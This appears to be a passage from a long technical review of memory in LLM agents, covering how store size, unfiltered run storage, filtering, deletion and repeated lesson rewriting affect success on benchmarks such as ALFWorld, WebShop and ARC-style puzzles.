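The paper describes the last row as a slight decline caused by redundant procedures. The 0.2-point difference is smaller than one task out of 134, so it is not evidence of harm. The row also doesn't test a store of 300, because the system found only 203 procedures to keep. The table does show that about 150 to 200 procedures were enough for ALFWorld.

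This experiment varies how much the system may keep, while the others vary how much experience it gets. Forouzandeh and colleagues report a separate learning curve for the amount of experience. Success rose from 15% to 45% over the first 570 trajectories, to 82% after 1,425 and to 87.2% after all 2,851. Each hundred trajectories added about 5.3 percentage points in the first stretch, 4.3 in the second and 0.4 in the third. The number of procedures reached 70, 160 and 187 at the ends of these stretches, so its growth slowed along with the gains in success.

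Again, the runs probably came from a stronger model. The counts of 2,851 training trajectories for ALFWorld and 1,624 for WebShop exactly match those of a dataset that *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) collected by prompting GPT-4 and keeping only the correct runs. Forouzandeh and colleagues cite that work and take baseline scores from it, but they don't say where their trajectories came from. They also mention procedures drawn from failed training runs, which a set of correct runs wouldn't contain, so the dataset may not have been their only source. If the runs did come from GPT-4, MACLA shows how quickly a small model can stop gaining from more of GPT-4's successful runs on ALFWorld.

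### A proposed scaling law for memory

In October 2026, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* proposed a general formula for curves like these. Four resources can hold an agent back: the experience it has gathered (E), the size of its store (B), the amount it can read per task (R), and the computation it spends on writing and maintaining entries (U). With each resource x measured against a reference amount, the proposal is

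ε − ε∞ ≈ max over resources of a·x^(−α).

Here ε is the lowest error rate that any memory method of a given class could reach, and ε∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited resources. Each resource has its own constants a and α. Because the formula takes the maximum, the scarcest resource sets the error. A performance curve therefore flattens when another resource becomes the bottleneck, and it should start rising again once more of that resource is available.

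The power law for store size comes from the simple case in which each task needs one unit of knowledge. Write the demand for the i-th most popular unit as pᵢ = c·i^(−s), where s is above 1 and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the K most popular units in the store, the unmet share is the sum of pᵢ over all i above K. For large K, an integral approximates that sum:

c ∫ x^(−s) dx from K to infinity = c·K^(−(s−1)) / (s − 1).

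When s = 1.5, the constant c is 1/2.612, or about 0.383, so the unmet share of demand is roughly 0.766/√K.

| Units stored (K) | Tasks the store can't help with | Points gained per added unit since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 15.2% | |
| 100 | 7.6% | 0.10 |
| 400 | 3.8% | 0.013 |
| 1,600 | 1.9% | 0.0016 |

Halving the gap takes four times as many units, but only twice as many with s = 2. Each added unit covers a rarer need than the one before, so the value of an added unit falls by a factor of about eight from one row to the next.

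This calculation is based on the number of distinct units of knowledge, but experiments are measured in runs, and many runs repeat units already met. If tasks arrive at random, n runs will typically have met the units whose probability is above about 1/n. There are roughly n^(1/s) of those, so the unmet share falls only as n^(−(s−1)/s). For s = 1.5, it falls as one over the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as many runs.

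The coverage argument assumes that the store holds the most popular units, that the agent always finds the right one, and that having it is enough to succeed. It leaves out most of what can go wrong, including lucky guesses that spread through a store and bad entries that crowd out good ones.

The full formula remains a hypothesis, with no exponents estimated from agents' results. The paper's measurements do support a narrower point, that the benefits of storing more and reading more depend on each other. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations, letting a model read 2,048 tokens of retrieved text instead of 512 raised its score by 0.89 points when the store held an eighth of the history and by 3.82 points when it held all of it. However, the benchmark tests recall of conversations and doesn't involve an agent acting in an environment.

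Agents also show some sign of a reading bottleneck. Wu, Zhou and colleagues raised the number of retrieved trajectories from 3 to 50 and found that success rates kept rising or held steady. Sarukkai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the trajectories in their doubly repaired store, and the fine-tuned model scored 96% on ALFWorld, against 93% when the unmodified model read a few of them at a time. The fine-tuned model also did better on Wordcraft (74% against 69%) but worse on InterCode-SQL (79% against 82%). On ALFWorld and Wordcraft, at least, the store contained more useful information than the agent could get from it by retrieval.

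The IdeaBench reversal fits the formula less well. When experience grows and everything else stays fixed, no term in the formula grows, so the predicted error never rises. A fall in performance doesn't necessarily contradict the proposed law, because the law describes the best possible method and Mem0 may be far from the best. But that also makes the law hard to refute, since any disappointing result could be due to the method.

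Existing data don't determine the exponents either. With Sarukkai and colleagues' plain store, the agent's ALFWorld error rate was 16% after 100 tasks and 11% after 3,500. If unlimited experience would eventually remove all errors, these results give an exponent of about 0.1, and halving the 11% error rate would take roughly 700 times as many tasks. If the agent would always fail 10% of tasks, the same results give an exponent of about 0.5, and the error rate can fall by at most one more percentage point.

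## What happens when agents store every run, good or bad

Sarukkai and colleagues' agent discarded its failed runs, and a judging model screened website runs before they entered the big stores. But an agent at work often can't tell whether it succeeded, so the simplest design stores everything. Xiong, Lin and colleagues compared that design with three alternatives in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025).

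### Three agents and four storage rules

The first agent answers questions about hospital records by writing code. It worked through 2,392 questions, reading the four most similar past runs for each. The second plans a car's path over the next three seconds. It handled 2,000 driving scenes, reading one past run for each, and a plan counted as a success if its average distance from the recorded path stayed below a set limit. The third reads features of network traffic and picks the type of attack from a list of 34. It handled 1,200 cases, reading three past runs for each. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

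Each agent's store started with 100 to 180 example runs. The first rule kept the store fixed, and the second added every run. The third used a language model to choose which runs to add. The fourth added only runs that matched the correct answer, as a stand-in for a careful human reviewer.

| Storage rule | Health records: score (store size) | Driving: score (store size) | Network intrusion: score (store size) |
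| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed store | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Filter by a model | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Filter by ground truth | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

On health records and driving, agents that stored every run did worse than agents that stored nothing new. The driving agent succeeded in about 160 fewer scenes than it did with only its original 180 examples. These scores are averages over the whole sequence, so they probably understate the final gap between the agents. The performance of agents that stored every run stayed flat or fell as the tasks went on, while the driving agent with the ground-truth filter kept improving.

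When an agent stores every run, the runs it adds are only as accurate as the agent itself. The health agent answered 13% of its questions correctly under this rule, so about 87% of the runs it added were wrong. The original examples were much better (the driving ones came from recorded drives), but the new runs soon outnumbered them by more than ten to one.

### How one wrong record becomes three

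Xiong and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call experience-following. When a retrieved run's task closely resembles the current one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the retrieved output. This helps if the stored run was right, but if it was wrong, the agent copies the mistake, the system stores the copy, and the agent can retrieve both on later tasks. The researchers call this error propagation.

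In an invented example, a clinician asks the health agent how many patients received aspirin in March. The agent's code counts prescriptions instead of patients, so anyone with three prescriptions counts three times. The code runs without an error and returns a believable number, and the system stores the run.

The next question is how many patients received heparin in March. The agent reads four records, and the closest match is the aspirin run. It changes the drug's name, keeps the rest of the code and gets a second wrong answer. When someone asks about warfarin in April, two of the four retrieved records contain the mistake, and they are the two most similar to the question. The agent repeats the mistake, so when it is asked about a fourth drug, three of the four records it retrieves are wrong.

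Deleting the aspirin record at this point would leave its two copies in place. A filter that checked results against the ground truth would have rejected the first run, but one that checked only whether the code ran to completion would have accepted all three.

Xiong and colleagues' main evidence for experience-following is that the average similarity between tasks and the average similarity between outputs rise together. Both are running averages over a growing store, so a shared upward trend could produce some of that correlation. A driving experiment gives stronger evidence. For each storage rule, they kept the same retrieved runs but replaced the agent's path in each one with the correct path.

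Under every storage rule, the agent at first did worse than its corrected version. The gap then widened when the agent stored everything or used the model filter. Because the two versions retrieved the same scenes, the size of the store and poor matching can't explain the gap. The remaining explanation is the errors in the stored paths. With the ground-truth filter, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 scenes the agent was slightly ahead of its corrected version.

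Bad examples can also hurt performance when an agent adds no new runs to its store. When Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the driving agent's original examples and kept the store fixed, performance dropped quickly within 500 scenes.

### What a filter has to know

The ground-truth filter is a best case that few deployed agents can match, since an agent that had the correct answers would have little need to do the tasks. Some jobs come close, such as programming with a good set of tests. For other jobs, the realistic option is something like the model filter, which had mixed results.

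On health records, the filter checked only whether the agent had signaled that it was finished. It admitted about 1,780 runs, but the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the admitted runs must have been wrong. The agent still scored nearly twice as high as it did with the fixed store. Keeping out runs that never reached an answer may have been enough to help.

The model filter scored 3.5 points below the fixed store on driving. The judging model was instructed to pass a plan if it headed roughly towards the goal, stayed in the drivable area and avoided collisions. But the benchmark measured distance from the recorded path, so a sensible plan could pass the judge and still count as a failure. At least 240 of the roughly 980 admitted runs failed by the benchmark's measure. Some of the errors that spread through this store may therefore have been acceptable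 driving.

The intrusion agent's score changed little. It got three fewer of 1,200 cases right when it stored every run, and only about 37 more right with the ground-truth filter. Each score has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points from chance alone, so the experiment supports a general warning against storing every run less firmly than the other two agents' results suggest.

*When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) gives a rough idea of how accurate a filter must be to help, in a simpler setting where a model answers questions from stored facts, some of them outdated. A perfect filter that dropped the outdated facts raised accuracy by 18.1 points. The experimenters then introduced errors into the filter's judgments. With 74% of judgments correct, the gain shrank to 1.5 points, and with 61% correct, filtering lowered accuracy by 9.8 points. The break-even point will differ for agents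 that store runs, but a filter that is right more often than not can still do harm.

### Deleting records afterwards

A system can also admit runs freely and remove the bad ones later. Xiong and colleagues tested two deletion rules. One removes records that the agent has hardly used lately (on health records, those it hadn't retrieved during the last 200 tasks). The other looks at how well the agent did when it read a record. If it has read the record in m tasks, the record's utility is

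u = (1/m) Σ Φᵢ,

where Φᵢ is the evaluator's score for the i-th of those tasks. Once the agent has used the record about five times, the system deletes it if u is too low. This is close to Sarukkai and colleagues' Q score, but the system applies it while the agent works, and one agent is enough.

With the ground-truth evaluator deciding both what to add and what to delete, the results were as follows.

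| Score (store size) | No deletion | Little-used records deleted | Low-utility records deleted | Both rules combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health records | 38.89% (1,012) | 39.04% (302) | 42.65% (784) | 42.88% (248) |
| Driving | 50.94% (1,178) | 50.94% (467) | 51.81% (846) | 49.81% (323) |
| Network intrusion | 63.33% (860) | 61.83% (148) | 67.67% (755) | 63.50% (82) |

On the health-records task, deleting rarely used examples shrank the store by 70% without hurting performance. Deleting low-utility examples raised performance by about four points on that task and on intrusion detection, even though all of the agent's own stored runs had passed the ground-truth filter, so a correct run can still be a poor example. On health records, the deleted examples matched their tasks about as well as the others did, but the agent's code resembled theirs much less. Each took up one of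 the four places for examples while giving the agent little to follow.

(As the paper writes the combined rule, a record must fail both tests before the system deletes it. That would leave more records than either rule alone, yet the combined stores are the smallest, so the system presumably deleted records that failed either test.)

A poor evaluator does more damage when it controls which runs are deleted as well as which are stored. When the model filter also rated utility, deleting low-utility runs lowered the driving score from 37.04% to 34.02% and the intrusion score from 60.67% to 53.08%.

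A small store can also lose something the agent needs. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* varied how many words of memory the system could put together for each question, using GPT-4o-mini and a perfect filter.

| Word budget | Accuracy | Share of needed current facts kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 13.7% | 15.7% |
| 40 | 48.0% | 52.0% |
| 60 | 74.5% | 82.4% |
| 90 | 80.4% | 83.3% |
| 150 | 80.4% | 83.3% |

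Unfiltered memory scored 59.8%, higher than filtered memory with a budget of 40 words. Accuracy stopped rising at a budget of 90 words because the filtered memory averaged only 59 words. The test covers 102 factual questions, and its budgets are tiny compared with an agent's store of runs. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) adds that a method can win a budget comparison through what it keeps or how it searches, and that some published comparisons let one method search material that others had to discard.

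*StateWise* (2026) reports that a single corrupted record could substantially impair a task even when everything else in memory was correct. Deleting the record reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed. Replacing it with verified evidence solved both problems.

### A store that is three-quarters failures

Xiong and colleagues' main comparison used a small model from 2024. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for similar damage with GPT-5-mini on ALFWorld and at first found none. Over two sequences of 100 tasks, an agent with an unlimited store of its own runs completed an average of 97.5 tasks per sequence, compared with 86 without memory. The agent rarely failed, so it had few bad runs to store.

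Reddy then deliberately added three invented failed runs at the same task after each real run. These distractors made up 75% of the store, which held 400 entries after 100 tasks. In the unlimited store, precision (the share of the five retrieved entries that come from a successful run on a closely matching task) fell from 20.2% to 12.4%. The distractors had the same task descriptions as real runs, so a search by similarity readily returned them.

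| Store in the polluted test | Entries at the end | Precision | Tasks completed out of 100 (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | – | 88 (80–93) |
| Unlimited | 400 | 12.4% | 95 (89–98) |
| Newest 50 entries | 50 | 3.8% | 94 (88–97) |
| TraceRetain | 50 | 16.6% | 97 (92–99) |

Keeping only the newest 50 entries lowered precision most. At four entries per task, those 50 cover only the last twelve or thirteen tasks, and three quarters of them are still noise. TraceRetain, Reddy's own method, gives each entry a weighted score based on features such as success, age, redundancy and how often the agent has used it, then deletes the lowest-scoring entries. Its precision hardly changed from the clean test. But the test favored the method, because success is one of the scored features and every distractor was a failure.

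The effect on completed tasks was much smaller, and all the intervals overlap. Even the heavily polluted store did no worse than no memory, and probably helped. One likely reason is that each entry records the outcome along with the actions, so the agent may have been able to see that a distractor had failed. In Xiong and colleagues' stores, by contrast, wrong runs served as examples in the same way as right ones. The polluted test covered only one sequence of tasks and used synthetic noise.

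### When an agent has only its own notes to go on

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) followed the feedback loop for longer, in about the simplest setting possible. The researchers invented a company and a financial figure for it, so that no model could know the answer from training. In the main test, the store began with ten records, nine of which gave the figure with one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight records chosen at random, answered a question about the figure, and added its answer to the store, which kept every record.

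Suppose a store of n records has a false share f, and the agent writes a false answer with probability g. The expected change in the false share after one step is

(fn + g)/(n + 1) − f = (g − f)/(n + 1).

The share of false answers in the store therefore tends to rise only if the agent writes false answers more often than they already occur there. At the start, that means more than 90% of the time. Four of the five models tested in the main experiment wrote false answers less often than that on average, but some of their runs still ended with a store that was almost entirely false.

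Of the first 15 runs, eight finished with a false share of 31% or less, six with 94% or more, and one with 51%. Most runs were heading towards their final result within the first few steps, when each new record still changes the store noticeably. The same start could lead to opposite outcomes, much as Sarukkai and colleagues' five identical trials diverged.

Corrections help more when they come early, because early records have more influence. Adding one true record to the original ten lowers the false share from 90% to 82%, while adding one to a store of 160 with the same false share lowers it only to 89.4%. Without corrections, 47% of runs ended up mostly false. With the same number of verified corrections in each case, that fell to 40% when they came last, 33% when they were spread out and 20% when they came first.

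One plausible safeguard, adding a new answer to the store only if it agreed with the majority, made things worse. Every model ended with a store that was more than 99% false. Once most records are wrong, this filter rejects corrections.

In this setting, though, the agent has no way to check the records, so believing seven out of eight that agree is reasonable. In a version with real facts, when every stored record gave the same false answer, the models copied it about 71% of the time if they had little prior knowledge of the fact and 41% if they had the most. Replacing random retrieval with similarity search also changed the results considerably.

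The effects of errors can also fade. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), experimenters planted errors in the conversational memory of two 7-billion-parameter models. The effect was strong in the next round and then gradually declined. Conversational memory changes with every turn, whereas a store that only grows keeps all its old errors.

### Testing a lesson before storing it

Checking a run's outcome is not enough if the agent draws a lesson from it, because the lesson can be wrong in its own way. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. After the payment fails, it blames the order of its steps and stores the advice to reorder them and try again. The failure was real, but the lesson recommends repeating it. (Repeated rewriting can damage even lessons that start out correct.)

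In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) treat each lesson as a hypothesis to test. A lesson must state when it applies, what to do differently, what should happen as a result and how to check. In one of their examples, an agent booking a round trip should set the trip type to "round trip" and fill in both dates before searching. If the condition were just "booking a flight", the same advice would be wrong for one-way bookings.

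The system tries out the lesson without storing it, on three groups of tasks:

- 8 tasks where it should help. The average score must rise by at least 3 points.
- 16 tasks chosen to expose overuse, such as lookalikes that need different behaviour. The lesson may fail on at most 5%, which with 16 tasks means none.
- 16 tasks the agent already solves. The average loss may not exceed 1 point.

If a lesson helps on some tasks but fails on others that a narrower condition could exclude, the system rewrites the condition once and tests the lesson again. In one run, it stored 104 of 380 candidate lessons. Another 101 improved performance on the target tasks enough but failed the other requirements, so a filter that tested only for improvement would have let in nearly as many unsafe lessons as safe ones.

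Without the tests for overuse, the share of stored lessons that later did harm rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, and the success rate on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites, fell from 39.8% to 37.4%. When a language model's judgment replaced the automatic checks, the success rate was 36.7%. The method therefore depends on tasks with reliable automatic checks. It can also require many extra runs, because testing one candidate lesson on 40 tasks, with and without the lesson, takes 80 runs.

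*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) reports a larger benefit from testing what enters memory. On ALFWorld, an agent using Qwen3.5-27B succeeded 61% of the time without memory, 73% with memory but neither admission test, and 96% with memory and both tests. Here too, memory helped even without the tests.

### Whether newer models still copy stored errors

Agents often follow wrong advice, at least when it looks credible. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, gave five models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 families plausible but wrong advice for tasks on WebArena. The models followed it at the first step 63% to 72% of the time, and the stronger models were not clearly better at resisting it.

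The stronger models lost more because they started with higher success rates. On the tasks where it followed the advice, Qwen3.5-27B's success rate fell from 49.0% to 23.5%, while the smallest Gemma model's fell only from 23.4% to 21.3%. However, people wrote the advice to mislead, and the 77 tasks were ones where memory had already changed the outcome for a Qwen model. With memories the agents generated themselves, across 684 tasks, one Qwen model lost 1.9 points and another gained 1.7.

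Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better in the experiment with the invented company. In all 20 of its runs, the store ended up mostly false, although the experimenters had predicted this would happen in fewer than half.

Storing every run can help agents even if they tend to copy errors. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested three recent open models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulator of school science experiments. One version of the agent stored all its training runs with their outcomes and retrieved five for each new task. After ten rounds, it beat the agent without memory in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of about 13 points on held-out tasks. Llama-4-Scout improved from 29.3% to 41.6% on ALFWorld, even though most of its unaided attempts failed.

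This is the most direct evidence against a general rule that unfiltered stores make agents worse. The stored outcomes may explain much of the difference from Xiong and colleagues' results, but the models and tasks also differ. Xiong and colleagues ran stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on driving, but did not test the store-everything rule with them, so their data can't show whether a stronger model would have avoided the decline.

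Memory can also lower an agent's score when the stored runs are good. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, gave coding agents short documents drawn from 300 solved tasks. The three weaker models gained between 1 and 4.1 points, but the two strongest scored lower, with Claude Opus 4.8 falling from 47.5% to 39.4%. Choosing the most relevant past run for the agent didn't remove the loss. The researchers suggest that the document displaced reasoning that would have found the bug without help. If so, filtering out errors wouldn't fix the problem. The size of the loss is uncertain because the test had only 99 tasks and one trial per model.

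## What happens when agents keep rewriting their lessons

A filter checks an entry once, but many systems then have a model revise and consolidate the stored lessons each time new runs arrive. This keeps the store short and lets later experience correct earlier conclusions. But each revision can also spoil a good lesson, even if every run it came from was correct.

### Workflows, a cheatsheet and a playbook

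In *Agent Workflow Memory* (AWM, 2024), a model reads completed runs and writes workflows, which later agents see in their prompts. A workflow for an online shop might be to search for a product by colour, size and price limit, open the best match, select the colour and size, and buy it. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) points out that such a store grows with the variety of workflows rather than the number of runs, so it stays compact.

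*Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single document instead. After answering question x with answer y, the model acts as a curator and turns the current document M into the next one, Cur(M, x, y). The curator never sees the correct answer, so it has to judge whether the solution worked and is worth keeping.

GPT-4o's success rate on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, rose from 10% to 99% with a variant that also looks up three similar past questions. With the same instructions but an empty document, it reached only 19%. Nearly all of the gain came from one entry, a short Python program that tries every combination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without code and improved only from 12% to 14%. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam rose more, from 23% to 50% (7 to 15 of 30 questions). Smaller models gained little because they produced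 too few correct solutions to store.

Once the document contains the Python program, GPT-4o needs little else to solve the remaining puzzles, so later rewrites can only keep the program or lose it.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Agentic Context Engineering* that Dynamic Cheatsheet lost almost all of its document of lessons in one rewrite on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. After 60 steps, the document was 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote it as 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached without memory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues call this context collapse.

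ACE, the method Zhang, Hu and colleagues propose, keeps lessons in a "playbook" of separate entries and never has a model rewrite the whole text. Each entry has an identifier and counts of how often the agent marked it as helpful or harmful. After a run, the model draws out lessons and proposes a few additions or corrections, which ordinary code merges into the playbook. Another step compares the entries' vectors and removes near-duplicates. The researchers report average gains over other methods of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

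### The same runs, in one pass or in a stream

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether repeated updating is itself harmful. Given the same runs, a model either read them all and wrote its lessons once, or read them in batches and revised its lessons after each batch. On ALFWorld, agents using the revised lessons scored 17 to 38 points lower than agents using the lessons written once. Sorting the runs by task type before writing lessons helped, and mixing task types within a batch made the revised lessons get worse faster.

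In a longer ALFWorld test of this decay, GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful runs. The much smaller GPT-5-nano then updated them 200 times, reading six more runs each time. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 used the lessons on 48 test tasks.

| Model using the lessons | Tasks solved without memory | Best score with lessons | After 200 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15 | 35 (after 20 updates) | 15 |
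| Qwen3.5-9B | 15 | 35 (after 20 updates) | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 19 | 41 (before any update) | 22 |

By the end, 21 of the 38 remaining lessons opened with advice to light the target with a desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 tasks. Two other lessons were identical. In a related run, GPT-5-nano merged 50 lessons into one in a single update, and the three models each solved 6 to 13 fewer tasks. These tests show that a weak model can ruin a strong model's lessons, but a stronger model might have rewritten them better.

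On ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini updated its lessons after every four runs. Whatever the size limit on the lesson store, scores peaked near step 20 and then declined through step 100, sometimes to below the no-memory baseline. In a longer version, the model went through 485 runs twenty times. The mean test score, which can be negative on this benchmark, fell from 7.45 after the first pass to −7.68 after the tenth and −8.66 after the twentieth.

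Scores fell most steeply on WebShop. The agent scored 0.64 with workflows that AWM had drawn from 8 examples, but 0.20 with workflows drawn from 128, the same as without any memory. Its score did not fall in this way when it read the shopping runs themselves instead of workflows.

### Puzzles that GPT-5.4 could no longer solve

Zhang, Lin and colleagues built a generator of ARC-AGI puzzles so that they could control exactly what a model learned from. Each puzzle combines one of six ways of selecting objects, such as the largest object or those inside a frame, with one of seven operations, such as recolouring or shifting them. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, had it write lessons from the correct solutions, and tested it on the same puzzles again. It solved 18 with lessons from a single pass, but only 10 after ten rounds of updating the lessons one puzzle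 at a time.

(The abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles that GPT-5.4 then failed, while the main text gives 54% as the share it solved. The plotted result is 52.6%, which is 10 out of 19, so 54% is roughly the success rate.)

The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage. When the team repeated the experiment ten times, the average score was only 70.0% with one-pass lessons, against 55.8% with streamed ones. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 without memory solved an average of 58.5% per run, or about 19 puzzles. The original 19 may well be the ones it happened to solve in one run. If so, it would have missed some of them on a second try even without lessons. The 14-point gap between one pass and streaming is a fairer measure of the harm from repeated updates.

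The wider set shows the decline more reliably, because each result covers ten runs.

| Memory | Mean accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

GPT-5.4 solved 33 out of 33 puzzles without memory because the team chose puzzles it could solve that way. But that choice can't explain the drop of almost 17 points between the first round and the tenth.

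In the first round, mean accuracy hardly changed, but GPT-5.4 now failed a third of the puzzles every time. It must have solved the other 22 about 83% of the time to reach that average. So the lessons probably made some puzzles easier but led it away from the answer on others.

### Agents that manage their own memory

A fixed update routine might simply be a bad one, so Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave four strong models control of their own memory through OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent. The models could inspect, revise and delete anything in it as they worked through the puzzle stream, and the team tested them on 50 puzzles along the way.

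| Model | No memory | Peak | Step 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The models' scores peaked between steps 32 and 128. Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its no-memory level, although Zhang, Lin and colleagues write in their caption that every model fell to or below that level after its peak.

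Each puzzle is worth two points, so GPT-5.5's rise to its peak amounts to one puzzle. The peak is also the highest of several noisy scores, which exaggerates both the climb and the fall. Comparing only the first and last columns avoids that problem and gives four changes of −10, +8, 0 and −10 points. These results are good evidence that the early gains didn't last, but weaker evidence that a strong model does worse with memory than without it.

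The same caution applies to a wider comparison of seven memory systems, in which every system ended below its peak on at least one benchmark. A final score can't exceed the peak, so some decline is almost guaranteed. On AppWorld, however, ACE fell by 50 points with GPT-5.4-mini, far more than noise could produce. With Claude Sonnet 5, it fell by 10.

### How good experience turns into bad lessons

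One cause is that the model groups runs that don't belong together. After ten passes over 19 puzzles of all six kinds, GPT-5.4's memory held a single lesson, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. On a new puzzle, the rule was to erase every object of one colour. GPT-5.4 followed the lesson, produced an empty grid and failed all ten tests. Without memory, it passed all ten with eight lines of code.

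Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. In a long ALFWorld run with ExpeL, the top rule began as advice for tasks where the agent examines one object using another, such as a book under a lamp. The advice was to find both objects first and then try the direct interaction. After 80 updates, the rule was to prefer the simplest action that advances the current subgoal. After 200, it was to "prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which is too obvious to be useful.

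This rule also had the most votes in the store, at 99. ExpeL counts edits as votes and keeps the total even if an edit replaces the rule's whole content, so the rule accumulated votes as the model kept rewriting it.

Leaving a condition out of a workflow can hurt an agent's performance. One of eight WebShop workflows was to go to the next page of results if the first had no plausible match, but it didn't define "plausible" or include a stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues deleted that workflow and changed nothing else.

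| 50 shopping tasks | Perfect purchases | Page turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini, all eight workflows | 7 | 421 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, without the page-turning workflow | 14 | 181 |
| GPT-5-mini, all eight workflows | 18 | 559 |
| GPT-5-mini, without the page-turning workflow | 23 | 246 |

These are single runs, but the fall in page turns is too large to put down to chance, and it fits the explanation.

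The third cause is overfitting to a narrow stream of tasks. On ALFWorld, ACE produced a lesson that the agent should put a hot mug straight into the cabinet. That was right for the run it came from, but other heating tasks end at a countertop, a shelf or the fridge. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues repeatedly fed a model puzzles of one kind, its performance stayed stable on exact repeats but collapsed on simple variations.

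Unlike copied errors, none of these lessons needs a failed run to start from.

### Which part of the update does the damage

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also restricted what the model could do at each update. GPT-5.4 received 400 solved puzzles one at a time and had to write lessons from each. The team then tested it on new puzzles of the same kinds. Without memory, it scored 38.6% on these.

| What the model may do at each update | Score after 400 puzzles |
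| --- | --- |
| Rewrite any lesson | 43.2% |
| Add lessons, with the earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not reword them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Write no lessons and keep the solutions themselves | 76.6% |

The paper's table doesn't quite support its conclusion that rewording existing lessons is the most damaging single step. Banning rewording and deleting raised the score by about 7 points, which is within the noise, while hiding the earlier lessons raised it by another 20. When the model received eight puzzles per update, hiding the earlier lessons lowered the score instead. It does seem clear that deleting lessons is safer than rewording them, and that a model loses some information the first time it summarises a solution.

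Even the worst version ended slightly above the no-memory score. And when the model waited for 32 puzzles before each update, with rewording allowed, there was no lasting decline. The score was 56.2% after 100 puzzles and 59.0% after 400. That schedule needs only about a dozen updates, so it fits the idea that damage builds up with the number of rewrites. (How often to consolidate is also a question for teams of agents.)

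### Keeping the records as well as the lessons

The obvious remedy is to keep the original runs. In one experiment, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave an agent one store for full records of solved puzzles and another for lessons. At each step, the agent could keep a record, delete one or turn several into a lesson. A second agent had to write lessons at every step and could not carry any records over to the next.

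The agent that could choose whether to write lessons wrote few, and it quickly filled its space for 50 or 100 records. It generally solved more puzzles than the agent that had to write lessons, and the abstract reports that it was twice as accurate. Almost all the benefit came from the records. When the agent could read only its lessons, it did no better than with no memory, and an agent that could not write lessons did as well as the one that could choose.

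The ten-run repeats don't show the same advantage. Agents with a choice scored higher than those without one when there was one puzzle per update (49.0% vs. 43.2%), but lower when there were eight (39.8% vs. 47.8%). The two sets of results would be compatible if the repeats tested only the written lessons.

The comparison on ALFWorld is more straightforward, with four repeats and every entry in the prompt.

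| Success on ALFWorld | No memory | Records of all runs | ACE | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52% | 91% | 75% | 69% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini | 51% | 82% | 60% | 46% | 48% |

A model had already condensed each run in these records, but it condensed each one separately and never merged them. The gap therefore probably comes from the merging and later rewriting. Lessons sometimes did better than the records on AppWorld, where Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 74% with ACE's playbook, 66% with all the records and 68% with no memory.

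However, records eventually outgrow the prompt. In the puzzle experiments, 400 solved puzzles took up about 250,000 tokens, or roughly 630 each. If ten agents each added 50 a day to a shared store, they would fill a million-token prompt in a little over three days. Before that point, length alone did surprisingly little harm. Padding the prompt with unrelated problems, from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 3.6 points and GPT-5.5's by only 2.2. But whoever runs the agents has to pay for those tokens on every task.

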